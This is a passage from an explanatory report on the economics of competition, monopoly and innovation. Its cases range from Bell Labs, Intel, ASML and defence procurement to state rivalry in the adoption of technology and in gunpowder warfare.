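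Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting by inventors living in the United States in technologies where Bell had been active and in closely related ones where it had not. Patenting followed similar trends in both groups during the 1970s but grew faster in Bell's technologies after AT&T agreed to the break-up. Between 1982 and 1990, it was 19 percent higher in Bell's technologies than if it had followed the trend in the related ones (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent).

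Changes in patent law in the early 1980s could have made companies patent more without inventing more. But telecommunications companies unrelated to Bell also raised their research spending, from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, which new rules might have affected, the increase in patents was still 16 percent.

In contrast to 1956, firms that already held patents accounted for most of the extra patenting (63 percent). This suggests that they had the skills to compete with Bell but had lacked access to customers. Inventors also explored a wider range of technical approaches, as the number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7 percent relative to the comparison. This supports the argument that a single dominant developer tries too few approaches.

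Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of other large companies, mainly IBM and Kodak, to estimate how many patents an intact Bell would have filed. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a gap equal to 24 percent of Bell's average from 1970 to 1981. By a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more patents a year that were highly cited, equal to 37 percent of Bell's earlier average for such patents. AT&T's research budget also grew, and the president of Bell Labs said that ideas were becoming products about 30 percent faster, although he had an interest in saying so.

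These findings are evidence against the first half of the common claim, since invention in telecommunications sped up when Bell lost its protected market. They are less reassuring about basic research, because a patent count over eight years could easily miss the loss of one invention as important as the transistor. As Griffith and Van Reenen point out, one patent may be worth billions and another very little. Four Nobel Prizes later went to work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, but a laboratory can depend for years on people it hired and projects it started under earlier arrangements.

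The result has a precedent in Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to exclude other refiners, much as Bell used its local networks. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, patenting in oil technologies rose by 15 percent relative to similar fields.

### Intel with and without AMD

Evidence from computer processors is more favourable to monopoly. AMD has long been Intel's main competitor in processors for personal computers. Nobody has seen how Intel would behave without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon estimated a model of how the two firms and their customers make decisions, then simulated the industry with Intel alone (*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, 2011). They measured chip quality and consumer surplus, the difference between what the chips are worth to buyers and what buyers pay.

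Goettler and Gordon found that quality would improve 4.2 percent faster without AMD, but higher prices would cost buyers $12 billion a year. An improvement that took 100 months with AMD in the market would take 96 without it.

The result depends on chips being durable. Gordon (2007), in *A Dynamic Structural Analysis of the PC Microprocessor Industry*, explains that the more of a durable good a company sells today, the less it will sell tomorrow, because buyers can keep what they have and wait for something better. So even a monopolist must improve its product to persuade old customers to buy again.

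Suppose a million people own an Intel chip, and a new one would be worth $100 more to each of them and cost $40 to make. If Intel develops nothing new, these customers buy nothing. If it develops the new chip and has no rival, it can charge almost $100 and earn nearly $60 million. If AMD has a similar chip and competition reduces the price to $60, Intel earns $20 on each of half a million sales, or $10 million. Buyers then gain $40 million in total, compared with almost nothing when Intel has no rival.

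The owners would have bought nothing without a better chip, so selling them one replaces little of Intel's existing profit. Arrow's argument against monopoly is therefore much weaker here, while Schumpeter's point about the size of the reward still applies. Goettler and Gordon estimate a much smaller difference than the one in this example, partly because a rival also encourages innovation by taking sales from a firm that falls behind.

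Their other simulations show that the result is not general. In a December 2011 version, they found that shutting AMD out of half the market would leave buyers better off, because the benefits of faster innovation accumulate. In a summary of the study, Goettler adds that competition increases innovation if the market is growing quickly, or if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. The Intel result is therefore a poor guide to strategic technologies, which often meet these conditions in their early years, when most buyers do not yet own an older model and governments will pay for performance.

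The model also assumes that firms pursue profit equally hard with and without a competitor. Griffith and Van Reenen quote the economist John Hicks's remark that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". If losing AMD made Intel's managers even slightly less ambitious, that could cancel out a 4.2 percent gain.

### Hard disks and the number of rivals

The processor study compares a market with one firm to a market with two. Hard-disk manufacturing offers a wider range, because the number of global manufacturers fell from about a dozen to three between 1996 and 2016. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) uses this history to estimate a model in which firms can innovate, merge, enter the industry or leave.

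In this study, firms' incentive to innovate rose as the first few rivals appeared, then leveled off as more joined. A merger that reduces ten firms to nine should therefore have little effect on innovation, while one that reduces three to two could have a large effect. This pattern differs from both the inverted U, in which too much competition reduces innovation, and the Intel estimate, in which the first rival slightly slows the leader's innovation. The exact relationship varied over time and with firms' productivity, so it may not apply to other industries.

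Merger rules can also affect innovation before any firms merge. Igami (2019) argues that firms are more willing to enter an industry and invest in research if they might later be able to sell themselves to a competitor. A ban on all mergers would remove that incentive, but with no limits, mergers would eventually eliminate competition.

Igami and Uetake used simulations to look for the best balance, judged by overall welfare rather than the speed of innovation alone. Summarizing the study, Igami concludes that the usual rule of thumb, which blocks mergers once three or fewer firms exist, is approximately right. However, the pair's 2016 draft recommended blocking them at five or fewer. Both versions used data from almost the same years, so the recommended limit seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model. The plateau is a reason to worry more about each successive merger,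 but it does not provide a reliable minimum number of firms.

### ASML's monopoly

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light with a very short wavelength to print the smallest features on advanced chips, including the AI processors that Nvidia designs. Unlike Bell, which began with a protected market, ASML became a monopolist because it finished developing EUV machines and its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, abandoned the effort.

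ASML's customers helped pay for the development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Intel and other chipmakers began funding EUV research at American national laboratories in 1997, and ASML joined the effort in 1999. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy 23 percent of ASML and contribute €1.38 billion to its research. The three companies were competitors, but they all needed the same machine. Chipmakers did not begin using EUV for large-scale production until about 2019.

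This history fits Schumpeter's argument that some projects are too expensive for several firms to attempt separately. It does not show that a monopoly was faster, because nobody knows when EUV would have been ready if Nikon or Canon had continued developing it. No study comparable to the studies of Bell has measured how ASML's position affects patenting, machine quality or chip buyers' welfare.

ASML has less reason than Bell had to restrict the use of its invention. It does not make chips, so it earns more by selling machines to every chipmaker that can afford them. Bell made telephone equipment and controlled the companies that bought it, so it could keep out better products from other manufacturers. A monopoly is therefore most likely to slow the use of an invention when wider use would threaten the owner's other business.

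At the end of 2025, ASML was the only company selling EUV machines. The Dutch government had not allowed it to sell them to China, where researchers were trying to develop their own.

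## What changes when the government is the only buyer?

ASML sells its machines to several competing chipmakers, but a company that designs a fighter aircraft or a submarine usually has to sell it to its own country's defence ministry first. The ministry also writes the specification, pays for much of the research and decides which foreign governments may buy. Because the buyer controls so much, the number of suppliers predicts the pace of innovation less well than it does in telephones or hard disks.

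### One contest, then twenty years of orders

*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) describes how the United States usually buys a major weapon. Two firms, or occasionally more, compete intensely for a contract to develop it. The winner faces little competition after that. It produces the detailed design, the factory tooling and some units for testing, then builds the weapon for as long as 20 years, negotiating a price for each annual batch as the only supplier.

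The government also carries much of the financial risk. Under a cost-plus contract, it reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, but under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps any savings and pays for any overrun. American contractors also choose some research projects themselves and charge part of the cost to the government as overhead. Schumpeter's argument that firms need market power to pay for research is therefore weaker here than in most industries.

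Motivating the contractor is harder than financing it. The contractor knows more about the technology and its likely cost, while the ministry knows more about the threat and which compromises it would accept. No contract can cover everything that will happen over 20 years, so the ministry needs the contractor to have its own reasons to make the weapon succeed.

### Production profits as prizes

The economist William Rogerson argued in 1989 that profits from production give contractors a reason to innovate. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) explains how these profits arise. Suppose a firm builds 50 aircraft a year at a fixed price of $100 million each, which covers its costs and a normal return. It then finds a way to save $4 million per aircraft. Government negotiators will eventually notice and cut the price to $96 million, but they typically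 take a year or two. If they take two years, the firm keeps an extra $400 million.

Firms bidding for the development contract know that the winner will earn extra profit on production. If they expect that profit to total $2 billion, a design that raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent is worth $200 million to it. An official who negotiated away all the extra profit would save money on the current aircraft but give firms less reason to offer a good design for the next one. Rogerson (1992), in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*, pointed out that the American rules on contractors' profits did not explicitly recognise this use of profit to encourage good designs.

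The incentive lasts only while the contractor can lose the profits. The government can buy fewer units, cancel the programme or bring in a second producer. Dominy and colleagues report that the threat of buying an existing aircraft instead put pressure on the maker of the C-17 transport. The government has less leverage over satellites because it often buys a few under a single contract that covers both development and construction. In competitions for those contracts, firms tended to propose radical designs and schedules they could not achieve.

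Direct evidence for Rogerson's theory is limited. Almost every major American weapon starts with a competition, so researchers have few uncontested programmes for comparison. Dominy and colleagues also found no study of how much reinvesting production profits in research adds to weapons innovation. They still concluded, largely from case studies and signs that investors value production contracts, that competition had been important in driving innovation.

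Long gaps between programmes weaken rivalry even if several suppliers remain. Suppose two firms have equal chances of winning a $2 billion prize, and each must spend $100 million a year to keep its design team together. If the next contest is three years away, each firm spends $300 million for an expected prize of $1 billion. If it is 20 years away, each would have to spend $2 billion for the same expected prize, so a sensible firm will move its engineers to other work. A count of suppliers would still show two firms until one declined to bid.

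Governments often preserve scarce skills by giving an existing team another project. In *The European defense market* (2017), Bellais and Fiott describe how France launched development of the Rafale fighter when its predecessor, the Mirage 2000, was entering production. But this practice also encourages firms to propose improved versions of what they already make. Bellais and Fiott cite an estimate that, in mature weapons, an extra 5 to 10 percent of performance can add 30 to 50 percent to the cost.

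### The American consolidation after 1993

In 1993 William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, told defence executives at a dinner later known as the "last supper" that falling budgets would endanger at least half of the aircraft, missile and satellite makers represented there. He urged them to merge. The Defense Department reviewed competition in the industry in 2022. OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022) reports the department's finding that aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government on large programmes, had fallen in number from 51 to 5. The department also found that tactical missile suppliers had fallen from 13 to 3 and fixed-wing aircraft suppliers from 8 to 3.

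The dinner may not have caused all of this. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the belief that the industry would have stayed fragmented without it. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) shows that the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon spending was roughly constant for nine years and began rising quickly in 1994, which is consistent with the dinner having had an effect. But budgets had been shrinking since the second half of the 1980s, so many of these firms would have had reason to merge anyway.

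The fall from 51 to 5 also makes the whole market look more concentrated than it is. The top five's share of contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, leaving more than two-thirds with other firms. Dunne and Smith (2016), in *The evolution of concentration in the arms market*, calculated that the HHI for the world's 100 largest arms companies rose from 0.02 in 1990 to 0.05 in 2001, then fell to 0.035 in 2011, equivalent to about 28 firms of equal size. But a ministry that needs a fighter can buy only from firms that make fighters, so the counts for individual weapons are a better guide to its choices.

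A merger of two aircraft makers might greatly increase concentration in one product and leave another untouched, so Carril and Duggan estimated the mergers' effects by comparing contracts across product markets from 1985 to 2001. They estimate that a merger between two firms with 10 percent of a market each, which adds 200 points to the market's HHI, raised the share of spending awarded without competition or with a single bidder by 7 percentage points. They also estimate that it raised the share spent through cost-plus contracts by 5 percentage points.

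Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in what the government paid after contractors merged. The costs of major weapon programmes followed similar paths whether or not the contractor had merged. They infer that firms could not exploit their market power because the government was their main or only customer. A firm that overcharges on one programme may lose the next, although this threat weakens as fewer other firms can do the work.

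None of these outcomes measures innovation. A weapon could cost the same after a merger but be less advanced than one two rivals would have produced. The shift in contract types may matter more, because Rogerson's prizes depend on fixed-price production contracts that let firms keep their savings. If the additional cost-plus contracts covered production, they would have reduced the reward for a good design. If they covered risky development, they may only have protected firms from unpredictable costs.

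The patent record is more worrying. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* compares patents from the six largest defence contractors and the firms they had acquired with other patents in the same technologies, weighting each by later citations. By this measure, the contractors were about 15 percent more innovative than their peers in 1976 and 15 percent less innovative by 2019, or 40 percent less excluding citations of their own work. Consolidation may have contributed to the decline, but so may rapid advances in commercial electronics and software. Patents also miss much of what matters in secret weapons.

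### Letting firms choose the problem

A sole buyer can slow innovation by asking for the wrong thing, even if many firms compete to supply it. A change at the US Air Force in 2018 provides a useful test of this. Its small-business research programme had always invited proposals on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. That year, alongside these "conventional" competitions, it began running "open" ones, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

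*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied to the programme between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an award from it before. Better firms are more likely to win, which would bias a simple comparison of winners and losers, so the study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently and the budget determined the cutoff, so firms near it should have been similar in other respects.

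An open award raised a firm's chance of later winning a military contract outside the research programme by 11.4 percentage points. The Air Force can use technology from the programme only through such a contract, so winning one serves as the measure of adoption. An open award also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with $50,000 for open ones. They seemed to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, but the result was only weakly significant.

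The freedom to choose the problem seems to have helped in itself, although open competitions also attracted younger firms, which might have done better under any rules. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional topics that drew a wider variety of proposals also led to more patents than narrower ones.

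Of the three main findings, the one on adoption is the least certain. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and Howell and colleagues could link a later contract to the firm but not to the technology it had proposed. The experiment also involved small projects, many with potential civilian customers. Its results are therefore more relevant to drones, software and the AI models that defence ministries now buy than to nuclear submarines, which a start-up cannot develop first and then offer to the Navy.

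### Second suppliers for the first chips

The early market for integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, shows how a dominant buyer can create competition. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first in 1958 and 1959. The circuits were too expensive for most civilian products, but the designers of the Minuteman II nuclear missile and the Apollo spacecraft needed small, light computers. At this stage, the government contributed mainly by buying large quantities of circuits that companies had already invented.

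Military buyers did not want a missile to depend on one factory, so they expected a second supplier for important parts. Texas Instruments was the leading supplier of Minuteman II's circuits, and Westinghouse and RCA made them too. Apollo's computer used circuits designed by Fairchild, but Philco later became their main manufacturer. A company that wanted these orders for its invention had to accept that competitors would learn to make it.

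In a 1971 study of semiconductors, the economist John Tilton reported that the average price of an integrated circuit fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968. Over the same years, the military's share of sales fell from 100 percent to 37 percent. Second suppliers probably helped lower prices, since they spread manufacturing knowledge and gave buyers an alternative. But growing production would have reduced costs anyway, and there is no similar market without second suppliers to compare with.

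Requiring a second supplier reduces the inventor's reward, which could discourage invention if orders were small. In this case, the government offered large orders to several firms, and a civilian market soon offered more. A second supplier is less attractive for a weapon bought in small numbers, because the government has to pay for two production lines and each firm gets less practice making the weapon.

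### From one launch monopoly to another?

In the early 2000s, the US Air Force had two suppliers of large rockets: Boeing, with the Delta IV, and Lockheed Martin, with the Atlas V. Both had expected many commercial customers, but that demand did not appear. In December 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses in United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Federal Trade Commission thought the venture would harm competition but allowed it, with conditions, after the Defense Department argued that it would help national security.

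ULA kept both rockets, so the government had a backup if one developed a technical fault, but it received no competing offers. ULA was highly reliable but expensive, and the Air Force paid it large sums to maintain its launch capacity in addition to the price of each rocket. ULA began serious work on a new rocket, the Vulcan, only in the mid-2010s, when SpaceX was about to enter the military market and Congress was restricting the Russian engines used on the Atlas V. Because these pressures coincided, the Vulcan can't be attributed to competition alone.

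SpaceX was able to enter because the government was not quite a single customer, as NASA and the Air Force bought launches separately. NASA helped fund the Falcon 9 rocket from 2006, and in 2008 ordered 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion. NASA later estimated that developing the Falcon 9 under its traditional contracts would have cost about $4 billion, compared with the roughly $300 million SpaceX reported spending. The Air Force approved the rocket for military satellites in 2015, after SpaceX had sued over a large order the Air Force gave ULA without competition.

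In 2016 SpaceX won its first contract to launch a GPS satellite, at $82.7 million. The Air Force said this was about 40 percent less than it had been paying ULA, which did not bid. Late that year, ULA advertised its basic Atlas V for $109 million. SpaceX had landed a booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. Reusing boosters let it launch far more often. SpaceX made 6 launches in 2014, compared with ULA's 14. In 2025 the Falcon 9 flew about 165 times and ULA's rockets flew 6 times, although most of the Falcon flights carried SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites.

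The US government has replaced one dominant launch supplier with another, SpaceX. The list price of a Falcon 9 launch rose from about $62 million in 2016 to about $70 million in 2024, but fell roughly 14 percent after inflation. In 2020, a SpaceX executive put the cost of a launch with a used booster at $28 million, so the company seems to have kept most of the savings from reuse, as a firm with weak competitors would. In June 2025, during a dispute with President Trump, SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, briefly threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, for which the United States had no dependable replacement.

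So far, dominance has not obviously slowed SpaceX's research. It needs launches itself and has a lot to gain from making Starlink cheaper, so it kept developing Starship, a much larger rocket, after overtaking ULA. Bell and ASML suggest a different risk, because SpaceX also sells launches to Starlink's competitors and could gain by delaying those launches. It has sold launches to Amazon, which is building a rival network, but its reasons for doing so could change.

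The military now pays to keep alternatives available. In April 2025 the US Space Force allocated 54 of its most demanding launches over several years. The table shows the expected value of each company's contracts and the implied average per launch.

| Company | Launches | Expected value | Average per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | about $210 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | about $280 million |
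| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | about $340 million |

The averages partly reflect different missions, but they suggest that the Space Force was willing to pay a considerable premium for second and third suppliers. These suppliers also have to deliver. In December 2024 and May 2025, SpaceX launched two GPS satellites that the Space Force had assigned to Vulcan, which was running late. The backup worked, but it increased the military's dependence on SpaceX.

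The Pentagon has since adopted a similar approach more widely. An executive order in April 2025 directed it to prefer commercial products and faster types of contract. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that programmes should keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts until initial production. This would extend competition beyond the point where Dominy and colleagues found it usually ends. In January 2026, another order sought to stop underperforming contractors from buying back shares and paying dividends. That could put profits at risk in the way Rogerson's theory requires, but broader limits on profit would reduce the prize for firms that perform well.

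### Would Europe gain from fewer firms?

European governments have the opposite problem of too many suppliers. Britain and Italy are developing one advanced fighter with Japan, while France, Germany and Spain have pursued another. Dunne and Smith thought that Europe had an unsustainable number of military aircraft companies and that no Western country except the United States could support more than one competitor. In *A Schumpeterian view of the interplay between innovation and concentration*, Lambertini (2023) argues that Europe should concentrate its defence research, preferably in a joint venture with a single laboratory.

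His model divides a fixed demand for weapons equally among n countries, each with its own firm. A firm chooses its research effort, k, and benefits from some of its rivals' discoveries. The effort it chooses is

k = (1 − cn) / (2n − β(n − 1))

where c is part of the cost of research and β is the strength of the spillover between firms. The next table uses the values in one of Lambertini's examples, c = 0.06 and β = 0.48. The last column is the improvement over the previous generation of weapons.

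| Firms | Total research effort | Total research cost | Improvement in each weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.249 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.109 | 0.19 |

Two firms together make slightly more effort than one, but each produces a much less improved weapon. Lambertini regards the extra effort as wasteful duplication. In this example, however, the monopolist spends more money, because the cost of research rises steeply as a single laboratory does more of it. It chooses to do so because it sells to the whole continent and earns a return on every unit, so the advantage of concentration here comes largely from the size of the market.

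In the model, each firm is also guaranteed its share of demand, so it cannot win orders from its neighbour with a better weapon or lose them with a worse one. Lambertini is therefore comparing one protected supplier with several protected suppliers. That describes much of Europe reasonably well, but it does not test competition. If two firms competed for a single European order, the winner would have the same large market as his monopolist, and both would have a reason to outdo each other.

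Lambertini makes two other assumptions that favour a single laboratory. The first is that research always succeeds, so a second team has no value as insurance against a mistaken design. The second is that the price rises automatically with quality, so the monopolist is sure to be paid for improvements. A real ministry with only one supplier would struggle to judge whether the weapon could have been better. Lambertini's case is strongest for expensive projects based on well-understood technology, where a second design would add cost but little benefit.

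European governments could gain much of the scale that mergers would bring by combining their defence orders first. In 2025 the European Union created SAFE, a fund that can lend governments up to €150 billion for defence, mainly for joint purchases, with a temporary exception for countries buying alone. A joint order can support longer production runs and still let two designers compete for it. Governments would have to let the better design win even when a foreign company made it. In 2012 Germany refused to accept a merger of BAE Systems and EADS, now Airbus, which shows how hard it is for governments to give up control of their own suppliers.

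## Does rivalry between states speed up technology?

European governments can protect weak arms makers partly because they no longer expect to fight one another. For centuries they did expect it, and many historians think the danger helped Europe advance. In the most thorough statistical test of this idea, *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted new technologies considerably faster when states were more equal in power. They did not study invention, for which the evidence comes from older wars and from models of arms races.

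### Why governments resist useful technology

Most countries import most of their technology, so their progress depends heavily on what their governments let in. Milner and Solstad cite figures showing that the seven largest industrial economies did about 84 percent of the world's research in 1995. A new technology usually harms someone, such as a canal owner who loses traffic to a railway. The losers know who they are and can lobby for import bans, monopolies or prohibitive safety rules, while many of the people who would benefit do not know it yet.

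The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no nation has stayed highly creative for long. The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes this to the growing influence of groups that profit from existing methods. He thinks Europe as a whole kept advancing because it was politically divided, so a ruler who gave in to such groups could fall behind a neighbour who did not.

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist, made a related argument in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016). He uses the term "creative insecurity" for when a government fears foreign military or economic threats more than trouble at home. He argues that such a government will accept the trouble that change causes at home. Taiwan and Israel fit this description, and so does the Soviet Union in 1931, when Stalin said it was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. But outsiders cannot easily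 measure a government's fears, and someone who already knows that a country innovated may decide that its foreign threats must have been larger than its domestic ones.

### A model of lobbying under threat

Milner and Solstad avoid this problem by using the distribution of power among states, which researchers can measure without knowing how much anyone innovated. In their model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology, from 0 (blocking it) to 1 (full support). Firms that use the old technology offer money, votes or other help in return for less support, and consumers offer the same for more. "Firms" and "consumers" stand for whichever groups oppose and favour the technology.

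With probability p, the country then has a dispute with another state. The other state's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between −γ and γ, so γ measures how unequal states are. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down, and slightly better technology would not have changed the outcome. If they are close, neither backs down and better technology raises the chance of winning. Close contests are more likely when γ is small, so the model defines the competitiveness of the international system as

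τ = p / γ

If p is 0.1, competitiveness is 0.33 when γ is 0.3 and only 0.11 when γ is 0.9. The government chooses the level of support, s, that maximises

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

V is the expected result of a dispute. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. As support for the technology rises, the firms' private benefit, g_f, falls and the consumers' benefit, g_c, increases. When τ goes up, each improvement in technology adds more to V, so the government supports the technology more. The firms also lobby less against it, because they would also suffer if the country lost.

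The link to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index comes from the same γ. With n states of average strength θ, the model gives

HHI = 1/n + γ² / (3nθ²)

For ten states with an average strength of 1, the index is 0.103 when γ is 0.3 and 0.127 when γ is 0.9. Greater inequality therefore raises concentration and lowers competitiveness. For their statistics, Milner and Solstad use a standard measure of system concentration that adjusts the HHI for the number of states:

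system concentration = √((HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n))

The concentration measure is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one has everything. Over the past two centuries it has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. The model assumes an even spread of strengths, whereas the real world has had a few giants and many small countries, so with eight or more states the model cannot reach even 0.22. It is therefore useful for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

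### Two centuries of adoption

To estimate the size of the effect, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and computers, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of track. They stopped following a technology once its heaviest user began to use less of it, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephones would not seem to be falling behind. They measured a state's power as its average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption.

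When system concentration was one standard deviation below its mean, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, use of a technology grew by an average of 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26. In a world of 100 states, that drop in concentration is like having about 15 equal powers instead of 11. At the faster rate, use doubles in about twelve and a half years instead of sixteen and a half. Equivalent changes in democracy, war or civil war had smaller effects. Concentration alone accounted for about 40 percent of the year-to-year variation in the average growth rate across all countries and technologies.

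The study also used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Past concentration helped to forecast adoption in tests using one to four years of history, but past adoption did not help to forecast concentration. This makes it less likely that adoption was driving concentration in the short run, but a third factor could still have changed concentration first and adoption later.

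The relationship held for major and minor powers, inside and outside Europe, and in the twentieth century alone. The measure of power partly reflects technology use, which could distort the result, since a country that adopts electricity will probably consume more energy. In their *Online Appendix*, Milner and Solstad therefore recalculated concentration without energy or steel, and separately without the country whose adoption they were trying to explain, but neither change made much difference. The problem is harder to remove over several decades, because industrialising early makes countries powerful.

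Sweden's first railways illustrate how rivalry between states might speed up technology. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and attempts to raise private money had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railway construction took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

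Swedish politicians had known for years that railways could move troops, so a new discovery does not explain the change of policy. Milner and Solstad attribute the change to a more competitive Europe. The case is good evidence that fear of foreign powers can overcome domestic opposition, but weaker evidence about the concentration of power, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. A war among the great powers would probably have alarmed Sweden however power was distributed.

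### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

All countries face the same system concentration in a given year, so the 82,567 observations in the main estimate contain fewer than 200 separate values of concentration, and these mostly change slowly. Anything else that changed worldwide at the same time, such as trade barriers or the price of oil, could produce a similar pattern. When Milner and Solstad controlled for the previous year's adoption in the worldwide figures, the immediate effect of concentration shrank by about four-fifths and was only just statistically significant. An effect that builds up over many years would produce this result, but two unrelated trends might also produce it.

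The result also depends on the measure used. One alternative counts the coalitions of great powers that could control at least half of those powers' combined resources. This count had no relationship with worldwide adoption once the analysis accounted for the spread of democracy.

The theory also predicts more disputes between countries when power is less concentrated. There were more military disputes worldwide in such periods, but the number of states also grew greatly over the two centuries, and more states can have more disputes. Concentration explains only about 1 percent of the variation in a fairer measure, the share of states entering a dispute each year.

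Milner and Solstad expected competition to matter more for technologies that help a country withstand a challenge. Their estimate of its effect did rise by about 20 percent when they left out televisions and cash machines. But in the appendix, it rose by almost 40 percent when they left out transport other than railways, which includes trucks, ships and aircraft. These are among the most useful of the twenty technologies in a war, so by their reasoning, leaving them out should have lowered the estimate.

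The study is even more limited as evidence about strategic technologies. None of the twenty technologies it covers is a weapon, and Milner and Solstad say their theory may apply less well to missile guidance or the machines that make chips, because the states that have these try to restrict them. They also found no link between concentration and the invention of the twenty technologies, though twenty inventions are too few to rule one out.

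### Hoffman's tournament of gunpowder

Philip Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) is about how gunpowder weapons improved. Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly, but Europeans dominated the technology by the 1700s. Hoffman thinks competition alone cannot explain this, because rulers elsewhere fought wars too. He asks when rulers would fight often and spend heavily on war.

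In his model, two rulers consider fighting over a prize, P, such as territory, trade or glory. Each pays a fixed cost, b, to take part, then chooses how much military effort to make at a cost of c per unit. A ruler who makes 60 percent of the total effort has a 60 percent chance of winning. If both fight, their total effort is

P / (c₁ + c₂)

The ruler with the higher cost, c₂, will fight only if the expected gain covers the fixed cost:

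P × c₁² / (c₁ + c₂)² ≥ b

The table shows what happens with a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 10 and a cost of 1 per unit for the stronger ruler.

| Weaker ruler's cost per unit | Weaker ruler's expected gain, after all costs | Total military effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 33 |
| 3 | Does not fight | 0 |

Armies in the model learn by doing. Each unit of effort is another chance to find a better gun, ship or tactic, and the loser can copy the winner before the next war. Innovation therefore depends on frequent wars, large prizes and rulers who can raise resources at similar, preferably low, cost. The rulers must also use gunpowder, since those who fight with older weapons learn little about guns.

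Western Europe met these conditions. Its main powers were at war for more than half the years between 1550 and 1700, and defeated kings usually kept their thrones, so rulers had much to win and less to lose. In related work, Hoffman estimated that a French infantryman's rate of successful fire grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1600 and 1750. Few industries improved that quickly for so long before the Industrial Revolution.

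Japan had similar incentives during its civil wars of the 1500s, and Hoffman credits Japanese commanders with developing volley fire, in which rows of soldiers take turns shooting and reloading, before Europeans did. The Tokugawa shoguns unified the country in the early 1600s and fought almost no wars for more than two centuries. They had little reason to improve their guns because they had no rival worth fighting.

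Qing China did fight wars, but for much of the period its main enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were less useful. A review on EH.net of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, describes two more reasons for weak investment: China collected little tax, and defence against nomads left less money for navies. The reviewer finds the argument about China convincing but expects specialists to dispute some details. India is a useful test of the theory because it had frequent wars and used gunpowder widely but did not lead in developing it. Hoffman attributes this to the political difficulty Indian rulers had in raising money and men.

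The theory explains more than a simple count of wars does, but it depends on several conditions that can be tested on only a handful of regions. It also measures success by military performance, although a society might have become richer if its rulers had fought and taxed less.

European states fought one another less in the nineteenth century, yet their weapons improved even faster. Hoffman extends the model to this "armed peace", in which governments kept spending to deter attack and could draw on much better science and engineering. A credible threat could therefore replace fighting as the incentive, provided armies could learn outside battle.

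### Leaders and laggards in the Cold War

States began to compete through research on a large scale only after the Second World War. Before the war, the major powers spent less than 1 percent of their military budgets on research. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, puts the later share at 11 to 13 percent. She also cites an estimate that in the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending but about 80 percent of its military research. An equal split of that 80 percent would give world military research an HHI of at least 0.32.

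American military research spending doubled in real terms between 1981 and 1987, while the defence budget as a whole rose by 38 percent, even though concentration alone would suggest weak competition in this period. System concentration was probably a poor guide here because it describes the pressure on a typical country, and the two superpowers were not typical. They were close rivals with a great deal at stake, and Hoffman's model predicts the most effort under those conditions.

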